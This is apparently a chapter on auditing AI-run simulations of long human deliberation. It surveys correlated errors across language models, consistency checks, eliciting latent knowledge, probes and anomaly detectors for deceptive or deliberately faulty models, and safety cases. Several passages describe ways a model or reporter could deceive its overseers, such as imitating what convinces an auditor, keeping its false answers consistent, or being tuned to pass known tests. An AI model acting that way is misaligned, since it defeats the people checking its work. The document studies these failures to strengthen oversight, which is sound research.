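*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then the researchers ran a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst gave correct results more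 than 99 per cent of the time. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, including two tests on which eight versions failed.

Versions from different universities shared faults. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it was useless. Some proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

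In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They varied the model, the software around it and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with an expected 115. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake, across companies and languages.

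Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, compared with 131 for the average group of three that decided by majority. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Most of the gain came from outvoting that program. Voting helped much less with mistakes the programs had in common, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

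Ron and colleagues trace many of the common failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In a simulated reflection, the deposited starting file is the specification. If its reading list leaves out the problem of copied minds, every simulator that starts from that file has the same gap.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately built versions fail independently, and that engineers have no good grounds for taking it as an axiom. The assumption is even harder to test for the final verdicts of simulated reflections. Nobody has a set of 300-year deliberations with known results, so an auditor has to estimate the correlation between simulators'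 errors from shorter tasks.

Language models' errors usually overlap substantially on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On another set, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

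Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Their measure is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

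Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. They compared only models of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that models judging other models gave higher marks to those that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. One simulator's model would therefore be a poor choice to grade another simulator's transcripts. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and does not establish what causes the similarity.

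Current models fit the pattern. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two replies was better. On one dataset, the three were correct about 92 per cent of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about safety, the correlation was 0.60. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges on both datasets.

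Two other studies come closer to what a simulator has to do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given, so a model's errors were errors about human judgment. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Differences in item difficulty explained little of this.

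A simulated reflection is a kind of forecast, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper takes its typical range for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, from other research. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so part of any such correlation isn't caused by how the models work.

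The figures vary a good deal by task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a small study with 62 tasks, the deviations of eight models had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's was only 0.12. In the simulated deliberations, all six models ended on the wrong side of the Shin-Kori question, while the five tested on America in One Room failed in different ways. An auditor should therefore measure the correlation for the simulators under comparison, using sub-debates that human panels have also discussed.

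If the auditor scores both simulators against the same panel, their errors can look more correlated than they are. When the panel happens to reach an unusual result, both simulators will count as wrong even if both are faithful, so two perfect simulators would appear to have perfectly correlated errors. Giving each simulator its own panel on the same question removes most of this effect but doubles the cost.

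### What independence would require

Two simulators can have the same faults because of their training text, their developers' methods, their personas, their debate rules or the software that writes their summaries.

Summaries are the easiest part to vary. The second team could use a different model to write them or have people do it. At $100 each, 200,000 summaries would cost $20 million, or 2 per cent of a billion-dollar run. If the simulation paused for a day after each simulated year while people wrote the summaries, it would take about ten months longer.

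The team only partly controls the personas. It can interview different people for the first simulated decade, but the model's tendencies will influence the people invented for later decades.

Both simulators must use the debate rules that the developer's claim specifies, which are the institutions, the voting rules and the reading list, or they will be estimating different things. The claim leaves other rules open, such as who speaks first, how many rounds there are and whether each prompt reminds the persona of its position. A one-line reminder of this kind greatly reduced how often simulated Koreans changed sides, so two teams that copied the same template could get the same artificial result. A third team could write its own starting file. Agreement would then support a broader claim about where human reflection leads, but disagreement would be harder to interpret.

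Hiring a different company to build the second simulator may add little independence. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Models from different companies can also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The auditor should ask each developer for a record of its model's origins, including any other models whose output it was trained on.

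Training text is the hardest to separate, because the most capable models learn from much of the same written record. Two teams could split that record by language or at random, but each model would then know less, and books in one half would still repeat arguments from the other. Even removing the overlap might not make the models' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. It lists common training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions among the possible causes, but its data were not sufficient to distinguish them.

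A weaker model may be a useful second opinion because it makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the mistakes of leading models and those of small, openly available ones, which were right about 66 per cent of the time. At those rates, when a leading model and a small one agree, they would be right about 95 per cent of the time, the same as two leading models with a correlation of 0.56. But the mixed pair would agree on only 65 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for the leading pair. A small model may also disagree only because it cannot follow a long moral argument, and its accuracy on short comparisons is little evidence that it can.

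### Testing one simulator against itself

The auditor can also test a single simulator by asking it the same thing in different ways. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed this method for systems whose answers people cannot check. The auditor asks questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are. If the system's answers violate that relation, at least one is wrong, although the test cannot identify which.

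Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning, but it sometimes changed the program's evaluation drastically. Such failures were rare in random positions, but a search designed to find them found up to nine times more. In other tests, GPT-4 predicted sporting records that got worse over time, and GPT-3.5 sometimes granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to their criminal record.

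Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to probabilities in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One of their ten checks requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another compares the probability a model gives an event with the probability implied by its answers about a second, related event. Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent chance that the reflection first concludes that artificial minds can suffer. It gives a 60 per cent chance that the reflection ends in "permit" if it reaches that conclusion, and 50 per cent if it does not. The overall chance of "permit" should then be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 58 per cent. If the model gives 70 per cent when asked directly, its four figures cannot all be right. The check is useful when a developer gets its probabilities by asking a model. Frequencies counted from a set of complete runs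 satisfy it automatically.

Forecasts vary slightly each time they are made, so Paleka and colleagues measure the size of an inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. A forecaster who gives 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its negation is roughly at their threshold for failure. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove particular inconsistencies, the forecasts did no better on other checks and became no more accurate. A developer could likewise tune a simulator to pass known tests, so the auditor should keep some tests secret.

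For a sub-debate, the auditor can reword the question, reverse the order of the speakers or the readings, change the personas' names, or replace "copies should share one vote" with "copies should not share one vote". People are inconsistent too, and a human panel might refuse to forbid something that it would also refuse to permit. A faithful simulator should reproduce such inconsistencies, so a difference between two wordings is a fault only if human panels don't show a similar one. It is best to start with changes that should mean nothing to people, such as swapping one common surname for another.

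By contrast, if a simulator reaches the same result whichever opinion starts in the majority, that consistency is a reason for suspicion, because real groups usually respond to the opinions their members arrive with.

Results also vary by chance from run to run, so the auditor would need about 100 runs of each wording to detect a 20-point change in how often a sub-debate passes a proposal. At $5,000 a run, that would cost $1 million. The same money would pay for one run of each wording in 100 different sub-debates, which would reveal a shift common to most of them but not a large effect in only one.

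### Interpreting agreement and disagreement

If one simulator ends in "permit" and the other in "postpone", at least one of them may be faulty, or both may be faithful to a history that could have gone either way. The direct way to tell these cases apart is to run both many times, but at a billion dollars a run, 20 runs of each would cost $40 billion. If the first ended in "permit" in 14 of its 20 runs and the second in 13, a single contradictory pair would be weak evidence that either is faulty. If the first always ended in "permit" and the second almost never did, the simulators would differ systematically.

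Giving both simulators the same packets is much cheaper. The second could re-run 300 of the first one's sub-debates for about $1.5 million. If its results differ from the first simulator's no more often than the first simulator's own re-runs do, the two histories probably diverged by chance or because of a lean too small to detect. If they differ much more often, at least one simulator is inaccurate about how people argue, and running the disputed sub-debates with human panels can show which.

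Errors are more common in disputed sub-debates, but sending only those to human panels would miss any mistake that both simulators make. If each simulator is wrong on 20 per cent of sub-debates, the results they agree on will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time with independent errors and about 16 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.6. About 120 panels on agreed sub-debates would probably distinguish these two cases, even if human panels disagree with one another 15 per cent of the time. This would use 40 per cent of the auditor's budget, and it would test the assumption of independent errors, on which the value of the simulators' agreement depends.

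### Deliberation between model families

A developer could also run some personas in the same deliberation on one company's model and some on another's. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) tested such mixed groups on questions with checkable answers. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first answered alone, then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree.

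When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, the answer they agreed on after discussion had a squared error (on a logarithmic scale) 16 per cent lower than that of the average of their three first answers. Discussion also improved predictions of which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted. The groups' forecasts of 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup were about as accurate as a betting market's, although the models had no recent news. On the jars and the conference papers, groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion.

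The mixed groups did better than their average member but often worse than their best. Google's model working alone beat the group on the jars and the football, and Anthropic's beat it on the papers, but nobody could have known in advance which model to trust. Other results are less favourable to groups. In *SLMJury* (2026), where models judged whether answers were correct, no debate did better than its strongest member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting without discussion. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

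These gains do not transfer directly to moral questions, which have no answer key. If three models discuss whether copied minds should share a vote and then agree, they may have found the better argument, or the two less confident models may have deferred to the most confident one. The conference papers are a closer comparison because the standard was a human decision, but reviewers had already made that decision.

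Discussion may make a simulation less faithful to people even where it improves judgment. A developer that uses mixed groups to predict people should therefore test those groups against human panels, as with any other simulator.

Mixing models also has a drawback for the auditor. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so if the developer uses all of their models in every sub-debate, a second team has no comparable model left for building a separate simulator.

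## Asking the simulator what it knows about its own errors

An auditor without a second simulator may still be able to learn from the internal workings of the first. A model can contain correct information that its own simulation contradicts. In the Shin-Kori replay, all six models correctly gave the real panel's recommendation when asked, but their simulated panels chose the opposite. The invented simulator's calculations might likewise contain information that real people would not have settled the year 8 vote on copied voters as its personas did.

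Any knowledge a simulator has of its own errors would be latent knowledge, which is whatever a model represents internally, whether or not it appears in the output. A direct question was enough to bring out a published fact about Korea, but asking a simulator whether its work is faithful is less useful. Developers train models partly on human approval, so a reassuring answer may only reflect what people like to hear.

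### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using an imagined diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. Given the current camera picture and a proposed sequence of actions, a model called the predictor outputs the video it expects the camera to record. Software searches through many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people.

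One of those sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still seem to show the diamond. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the camera would be filming a picture.

The proposed remedy is a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal calculations. Developers train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?", using cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One translates the predictor's internal representation into human terms, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. They agree in training because people believe the truth in those cases, but when the thief has left a picture, the first answers "no" and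 the second answers "yes". If people mislabel even a few training cases, the second reporter fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues call the first reporter the direct translator and the second the human simulator. "Imitator" is a clearer name for the second when the audited system itself simulates humans.

### Why a simulator of human debate is a harder case

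The auditor of a simulated reflection wants to know whether real people would have ended a sub-debate as the personas did. The translator would report what the simulator represents about those people, whereas the imitator would report what an auditor would believe after reading the record. An auditor would usually believe that a courteous, well-argued debate is realistic.

In the vault case, an imitator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from a video. The predictor may have little other use for such a model, so designers can hope to make imitation require a lot of extra computation. A simulator of human debate, however, already models in detail how people respond to what they read, so a reporter only has to run that model with the auditor as another persona to imitate the auditor.

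The two reporters are easy to confuse because both give answers about human judgment. One gives the correct answer, which is what twelve people would conclude after discussing copied voters. The other gives what one person would conclude after reading a simulated discussion of them. The material is nearly the same in both cases, and the answers will often be the same too.

The auditor has an advantage over the vault's owner, because human panels can establish what people decide on present-day questions, however convincing the record looked beforehand.

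### Training on questions that people can check

The obvious plan is to train a reporter on early, self-contained sub-debates that panels have tested, and hope that it remains accurate for year 240. To favour the translator over a reporter that imitates the record's readers, the training set needs cases in which the record misleads those readers. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea for the vault, in which one person operates the machinery, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. An auditor could ask readers to judge each record before a panel votes on it. A reporter that imitates the readers would then score worse wherever the panels show that the readers were wrong.

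However, a reporter could pass this test by imitating a better observer. In the vault, it could imitate someone who checks for every trick a human operator might think of, but it would then fail when the AI used a trick based on physics that nobody knows. In the audit, it could imitate an expert on the people of 2030. It would keep matching the panels, but would misjudge the people of year 240 just as the expert would.

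AI assistance helps the observers judge better, but the simulator may still know things they don't. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a model could produce some kinds of knowledge far more efficiently than any process that also makes people understand them.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on labels of varying quality, instead of a single standard, so that developers can later draw on what the model has learned about an ideal evaluator. An auditor might supply labels from single readers, single panels and groups of thirty panels, then ask the model for the result that unlimited panels would give. The lower-quality labels would then still be of some use. But no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model might extrapolate towards whatever would convince an increasingly careful reader.

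### Penalties meant to favour the translator

If both reporters give the same answers in training, developers can try to penalise the imitator for how it reaches them. They could penalise complexity, because the imitator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Christiano and colleagues object that a very large predictor with unfamiliar concepts might need a dictionary longer than the model of human reasoning. A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Both penalties are much less effective for a simulator of people, because the imitator can reuse the simulator's own model of human reasoning.

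Another option is to penalise a reporter for relying on the last stages of the calculation. The translator can detect the theft as soon as the predictor has worked it out, while the imitator has to wait for the finished video. An auditor could similarly attach the reporter to the simulator's state before any persona has spoken, when there is no transcript yet that could seem convincing. But a predictor may work out early that nobody will notice the theft, and a simulator might likewise represent from the start that the debate will read well.

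Developers can also compare answers across cases. Suppose two simulated debates contain the same unrealistic change of mind, but the persona gives a polished reason for it in only one. An imitator would report a fault only in the other, and this inconsistency would expose it. Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent too, though they think some consistency check might make this too difficult.

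Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since an imitator uses only the video. But a reporter could earn that reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

These counterexamples are hypothetical. The researchers wanted a method that works however the model thinks, so they rejected any penalty that could fail in some conceivable case. A rejected penalty might still work on a particular simulator, but the auditor would need evidence from that simulator before relying on it. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a method of the kind the researchers wanted exists.

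### Looking for the truth without labels

Experimenters have asked a more modest question, which is whether anyone can read true answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Contrast-consistent search*, introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), does this without any correct answers to learn from. It puts each question to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average of each group, so that the difference between the two words does not dominate. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to assign a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" version and p⁻ to the "No" version. The probe has to make this quantity small:

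(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

Any yes-or-no property of a question can fit this pattern as well as truth does. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 whenever a question's packet mentions copied minds, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. It would get a perfect score of zero without having learned anything about truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the test, and found in experiments that such methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent. They expected later methods to have the same trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.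 A simulated reflection contains many such characters, so a probe that classifies "artificial minds can suffer" as true in year 240 might have found the simulator's estimate of what real people would think, or only what one persona believes.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) offered a partial remedy, which is to normalise groups of similar examples separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran preliminary tests of this remedy and other variations for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, and the results did not change their view of the difficulty. Their main experiments covered contrast-consistent search, other probes, and prompts that reuse the model's own earlier answers as examples. When they added a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more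 than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether public statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

They also tested what happens when errors are rare, as an auditor would hope they are. The researchers had detectors tell malicious computer commands from safe ones and measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random malicious command higher than a random safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. A probe trained on a separate set of easy, labelled statements reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. These were Llama models from 2024, so the figures may understate what is possible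 with current models.

### Models trained to make known errors

Researchers can train a model to make errors on purpose, so that they know which of its answers are wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) introduced models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple probes could recover the right answer from the activations even when the output was wrong. An auditor could have a copy of the simulator trained so that its personas always give way to the majority under a particular moderator, then check whether a probe finds those debates. This needs no panels, but the planted error may be easier to find than a natural one.

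Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried to detect the faulty answers without knowing what truth looks like inside the model. Their detectors learned what normal processing looks like on easy questions with correct answers, and then flagged departures from it on harder ones. A typical measure of departure is the Mahalanobis distance,

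√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the new set of activations, μ is the average over the trusted examples, and Σ describes how the trusted examples vary. A difference counts for more in a direction where the trusted examples hardly vary.

The researchers replaced Alice and Bob with 32 names and tested on names the detectors had not seen. Detection usually became harder, which suggests that the earlier detectors partly recognised the name. The results depended heavily on the task. Averaged over detectors, AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.97 for every kind of arithmetic. For judging a text's sentiment, it was 0.49 with one model and 0.53 with the other, no better than guessing. For city populations, it was 0.91 with Mistral 7B but 0.49 with Llama 3.1 8B, even though Llama had learned the faulty behaviour. No detector worked for every model and task, and judging how people would argue seems closer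 to judging sentiment than to doing arithmetic.

Anomaly detection has two further problems in a long simulation. If the trusted examples come from the first decade, almost everything in year 240 will look unusual, including moral change that real people would also have gone through. If the personas give way to majorities too easily in every debate, they also do so in the trusted examples, so the detector will not flag it. The method is better suited to faults that appear occasionally, such as a hidden instruction that changes results on one topic.

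### Recent probes, explainers and assistants

Probes for deliberate deception have produced better results. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced one on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.963 on role-played deception. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary responses, the probe caught 86.7 per cent of the deceptive ones.

Suppose a probe did equally well at finding unfaithful sub-debates, and that 2,000 of the 200,000 were unfaithful. It would flag about 1,730 of these along with about 1,980 faithful ones. Nearly half of the flagged sub-debates would be unfaithful, compared with one in a hundred in a random sample, so panels would find far more errors by checking the flagged ones. But a simulator can misjudge people without deceiving anyone, and a deception probe can't detect an error if the model contains no sign that the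 result is false.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They were able to recover the word using only the model's inputs and outputs, and also by examining its internal calculations. They describe this as a proof of concept, and a single word is a much simpler secret than a view about how a debate should have gone.

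An explainer gives a fuller answer than a probe, which returns only a score. *Split Personality Training* mentions two systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train a separate model to interpret activations. Its own method trains a second personality within the model and gives that personality direct access to the model's internal states. The paper cites evidence that models explain their own computations better than other models do. With either design, the auditor could ask what the simulator represented about real voters just before the year 8 vote. But a trained explainer is a kind of reporter, so the auditor still has to find out whether it translates or imitates. The second personality could also be another character whose views the simulator is making up.

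Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes an assistant whose answers people can check by experiment. The assistant would turn a question about a model into a short computer program, then suggest inputs for which the program should give a certain result. To test whether one line of instructions changes the personas' votes, for example, the program would run a set of sub-debates with and without the line and measure the difference. The assistant would name the kind of sub-debate where the difference should be large, and a person could run the program to check.

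Transluce plans to train the assistant to predict the results of about 100,000 such programs with about 10,000 inputs each, or roughly a trillion tokens. Running the programs would supply the correct results, so nobody would have to label the data. The plan sets targets for each stage of development.

If the assistant works, it would avoid much of the problem of the two reporters, because the auditor would rely on the experiment rather than the assistant's word. However, experiments on a simulator show how the simulator behaves, and fidelity also depends on how people behave. Transluce's example programs mostly use other language models to judge the results, and in this audit those models could make the same mistakes about people as the simulator. The plan also allows human judges, but each panel a program called for would cost as much as any other panel.

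### When there may be nothing to elicit

All of these methods assume that the model represents the right answer somewhere. Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model knows something it is not reporting: the question concerns a definite fact in the world, the fact has observable effects, some feature of the model's calculations tracks the fact, and the model performs better in training because that feature tracks it.

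The way people in 2030 would vote on copied minds could pass this test, because training text is full of people reacting to arguments, and a model that anticipates those reactions predicts the text better. Their vote after another 240 years of debate fails the test because nobody has observed such a vote, so training could not have rewarded a feature for tracking it. That vote may not even have a single answer, since the same starting point could lead to different histories.

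*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) compared probing models with asking them on two tasks. For finding texts with similar rhetorical structure, probes on openly available models revealed much more than questions did. For finding stories with analogous plots, both methods did about equally badly, scoring around 0.35 out of 1. When a probe does no better than a question, the model may lack the answer or may contain it in a form the probe can't read. Stronger commercial models scored 0.82 on the story task when asked, so the task can be done, even though the weaker models apparently lacked the answers.

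An auditor can't rely on a probe to show when an answer is missing. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no correct answer, and looked for methods that would be less confident about the political claims. Several methods ranked the maths solutions well, but all were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. A reporter might likewise give a precise probability for year 240 without any basis. The auditor can test for this with a proposal on which many panels have split evenly, for which a sound reporter should give a probability near one half.

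The wording of a question can also make it unanswerable. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that bad air causes influenza and who ask about bad air to an AI that models the disease in terms of viruses. Some of their questions have no clearly right answer. An auditor in 2030 who asks whether the simulated citizens of year 240 "freely" accepted AI successors may face the same problem, because the word may not fit that society.

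Christiano and colleagues would therefore limit elicitation to plain questions about nearby events, and they sketch a way to reach distant judgments from such questions. A person uses the AI's answers to judge what would happen to them over the next day, and chooses whom to trust with the next decision, normally their own later self. That person chooses in the same way, and after a very long chain the last one judges what the AI should do now. The researchers accept that errors could build up along the chain, but point out that people who grow and change without AI run the same risk. An auditor could likewise ask about one small step at a time, such as whether a persona changed sides for a reason that would have moved a real person. The simulator may represent something about that even in a debate late in the reflection.

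### Using human panels as labels

Panels could supply both the training labels and the test for a reporter, but a single panel's verdict is a poor label for rare errors. If 1 per cent of sub-debates are unfaithful and two panels disagree 15 per cent of the time, 300 panels on a random sample of sub-debates would contradict the simulator about 47 times. Only two or three of those contradictions would involve an unfaithful sub-debate, so a reporter trained on them would mostly learn noise.

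Assigning 30 panels to each sub-debate gives much better labels, but the budget would then cover too few sub-debates to train a reporter. The auditor would do better to train the reporter on planted errors and on replays of real deliberations whose results are unpublished.

The panels are more useful for testing a finished reporter. Suppose a third of the sub-debates it flags are unfaithful and almost none of the others are. Panels would then contradict the simulator in about 38 per cent of the flagged sub-debates and 15 per cent of the rest. About 90 panels, split evenly between the two groups, would probably be enough to detect the difference, leaving 210 for other checks.

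A reporter that passes would give the auditor a reason to send more panels to the sub-debates it flags. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence, particularly for later centuries. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method like this can fail without anyone noticing when nobody has correct answers to compare with, and no panel can supply them for year 240.

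## Reaching a decision from mixed results

An auditor who runs several of these checks will probably get conflicting results. The order of the checks matters because a bad enough result ends the audit, so the later checks don't need to be run. The final decision depends on how far the checks share the same weaknesses.

### Which checks to run first

Suppose check A costs c_A and has a probability q_A of ending the audit, and check B has a cost c_B and a probability q_B. Running A first costs, on average,

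c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B

so A should come first whenever q_A ÷ c_A is greater than q_B ÷ c_B. Suppose that re-running 300 sub-debates costs $1.5 million and has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a false record, while 300 human panels cost $60 million and have a 40 per cent chance of failing the simulator. Starting with the re-runs costs $58.5 million on average, against $60.9 million for starting with the panels, even though the panels are eight times as likely to end the audit.

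*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives similar advice on working through doubts about an AI system. It recommends starting with doubts that take little effort to investigate and are likely to prove justified. It also recommends giving priority to doubts that would force large changes, because such changes can make earlier work useless.

| Check | What it tests | Main assumption | Rough cost | What a failure indicates |
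|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the claim and recounting the votes | Whether the claim is testable and the verdict follows from the record | The developer has deposited the rules | Staff time | The developer must restate the claim or withdraw the verdict |
| Re-running 300 sub-debates | Execution fidelity | The computation is repeatable | $1.5 million | Tampering, an undeclared model or a numerical mismatch |
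| Re-runs with new wording or no discussion | What drives the votes | People would not respond in the same way | $2.5 million | Instructions or labels matter more than arguments |
| Second simulator on the same 300 packets | Dependence on one model | The models make different errors | $1.5 million | At least one simulator misjudges people |
| Six short branches, three of them altered | Robustness | People would respond to the changes as the personas do | $40 million | A few results may decide the verdict |
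| 300 human panels | Local fidelity | Briefed people can stand in for later generations | $60 million | The simulator misjudges people, or the briefing failed |
| Probe or reporter | Signs of error inside the model | The model represents the right answer | Development, plus $18 million for 90 test panels | Where to send more panels |
| Cross-examination | Particular decisive errors | The challenger is honest and has different blind spots | $6 million per dispute | A result or class of results is wrong |
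| Another full simulation | Whether the verdict recurs | The simulators' errors are not shared | $1 billion | Chance or a faulty simulator |

Cross-examination is cheap, but it comes late in the table because a successful challenge to the year 8 vote would require continuing the simulation from that point, at a cost of about $970 million. The challenger can still read the record early, and the auditor should reserve some panels for the challenger's objections.

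If the developer repairs the simulator after a failure, the auditor should start again with a new root and a new sample. A developer who could keep resubmitting against the same 300 sub-debates would eventually pass by fitting the simulator to them.

### A safety case for the verdict

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

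*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Four claims support the conclusion that the agent will not cause unacceptable harm: training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, an agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases, continued training keeps that share from growing once the agent is at work, and the setting can tolerate that many errors. Each claim divides into narrower ones, down to evidence such as a proof or an experiment. The diagram also includes "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and empty boxes where no evidence exists yet.

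The sketch's argument that good debaters are correct relies on a hypothetical process called M, in which simulated human judges would decide every possible argument and counterargument. M is impractical to run, so the argument requires evidence that debate gives nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers are mostly true. The argument for a simulated reflection has the same structure, with 300 years of human debate in place of M.

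A case for acting on "permit" would need six premises:

1. The declared models, rules and inputs produced the record. Re-runs can provide good evidence for this, though they could miss a few altered records.
2. Nearly all sub-debates end as human groups would end them. Panels can test this for present-day questions, but the published tests of shorter deliberations are mostly discouraging, and nobody can test it directly for later centuries.
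3. The remaining errors are too few to change the verdict. Theory explains why this would matter, but no evidence shows that any simulated reflection is robust.
4. Real people would have held roughly these debates, with roughly these packets. There is no evidence for this beyond the first simulated years.
5. A conclusion that people would reach in this way is a good guide to what they should do. This is a philosophical claim, and critics of the long reflection dispute it.
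6. The decision can tolerate the remaining chance of error. This may be true of a limited trial but is hard to defend for a permanent handover.

The debate sketch avoids the hardest of these premises. It excludes questions that involve value judgments, and it applies only where serious harm would require many bad actions. Even so, it concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

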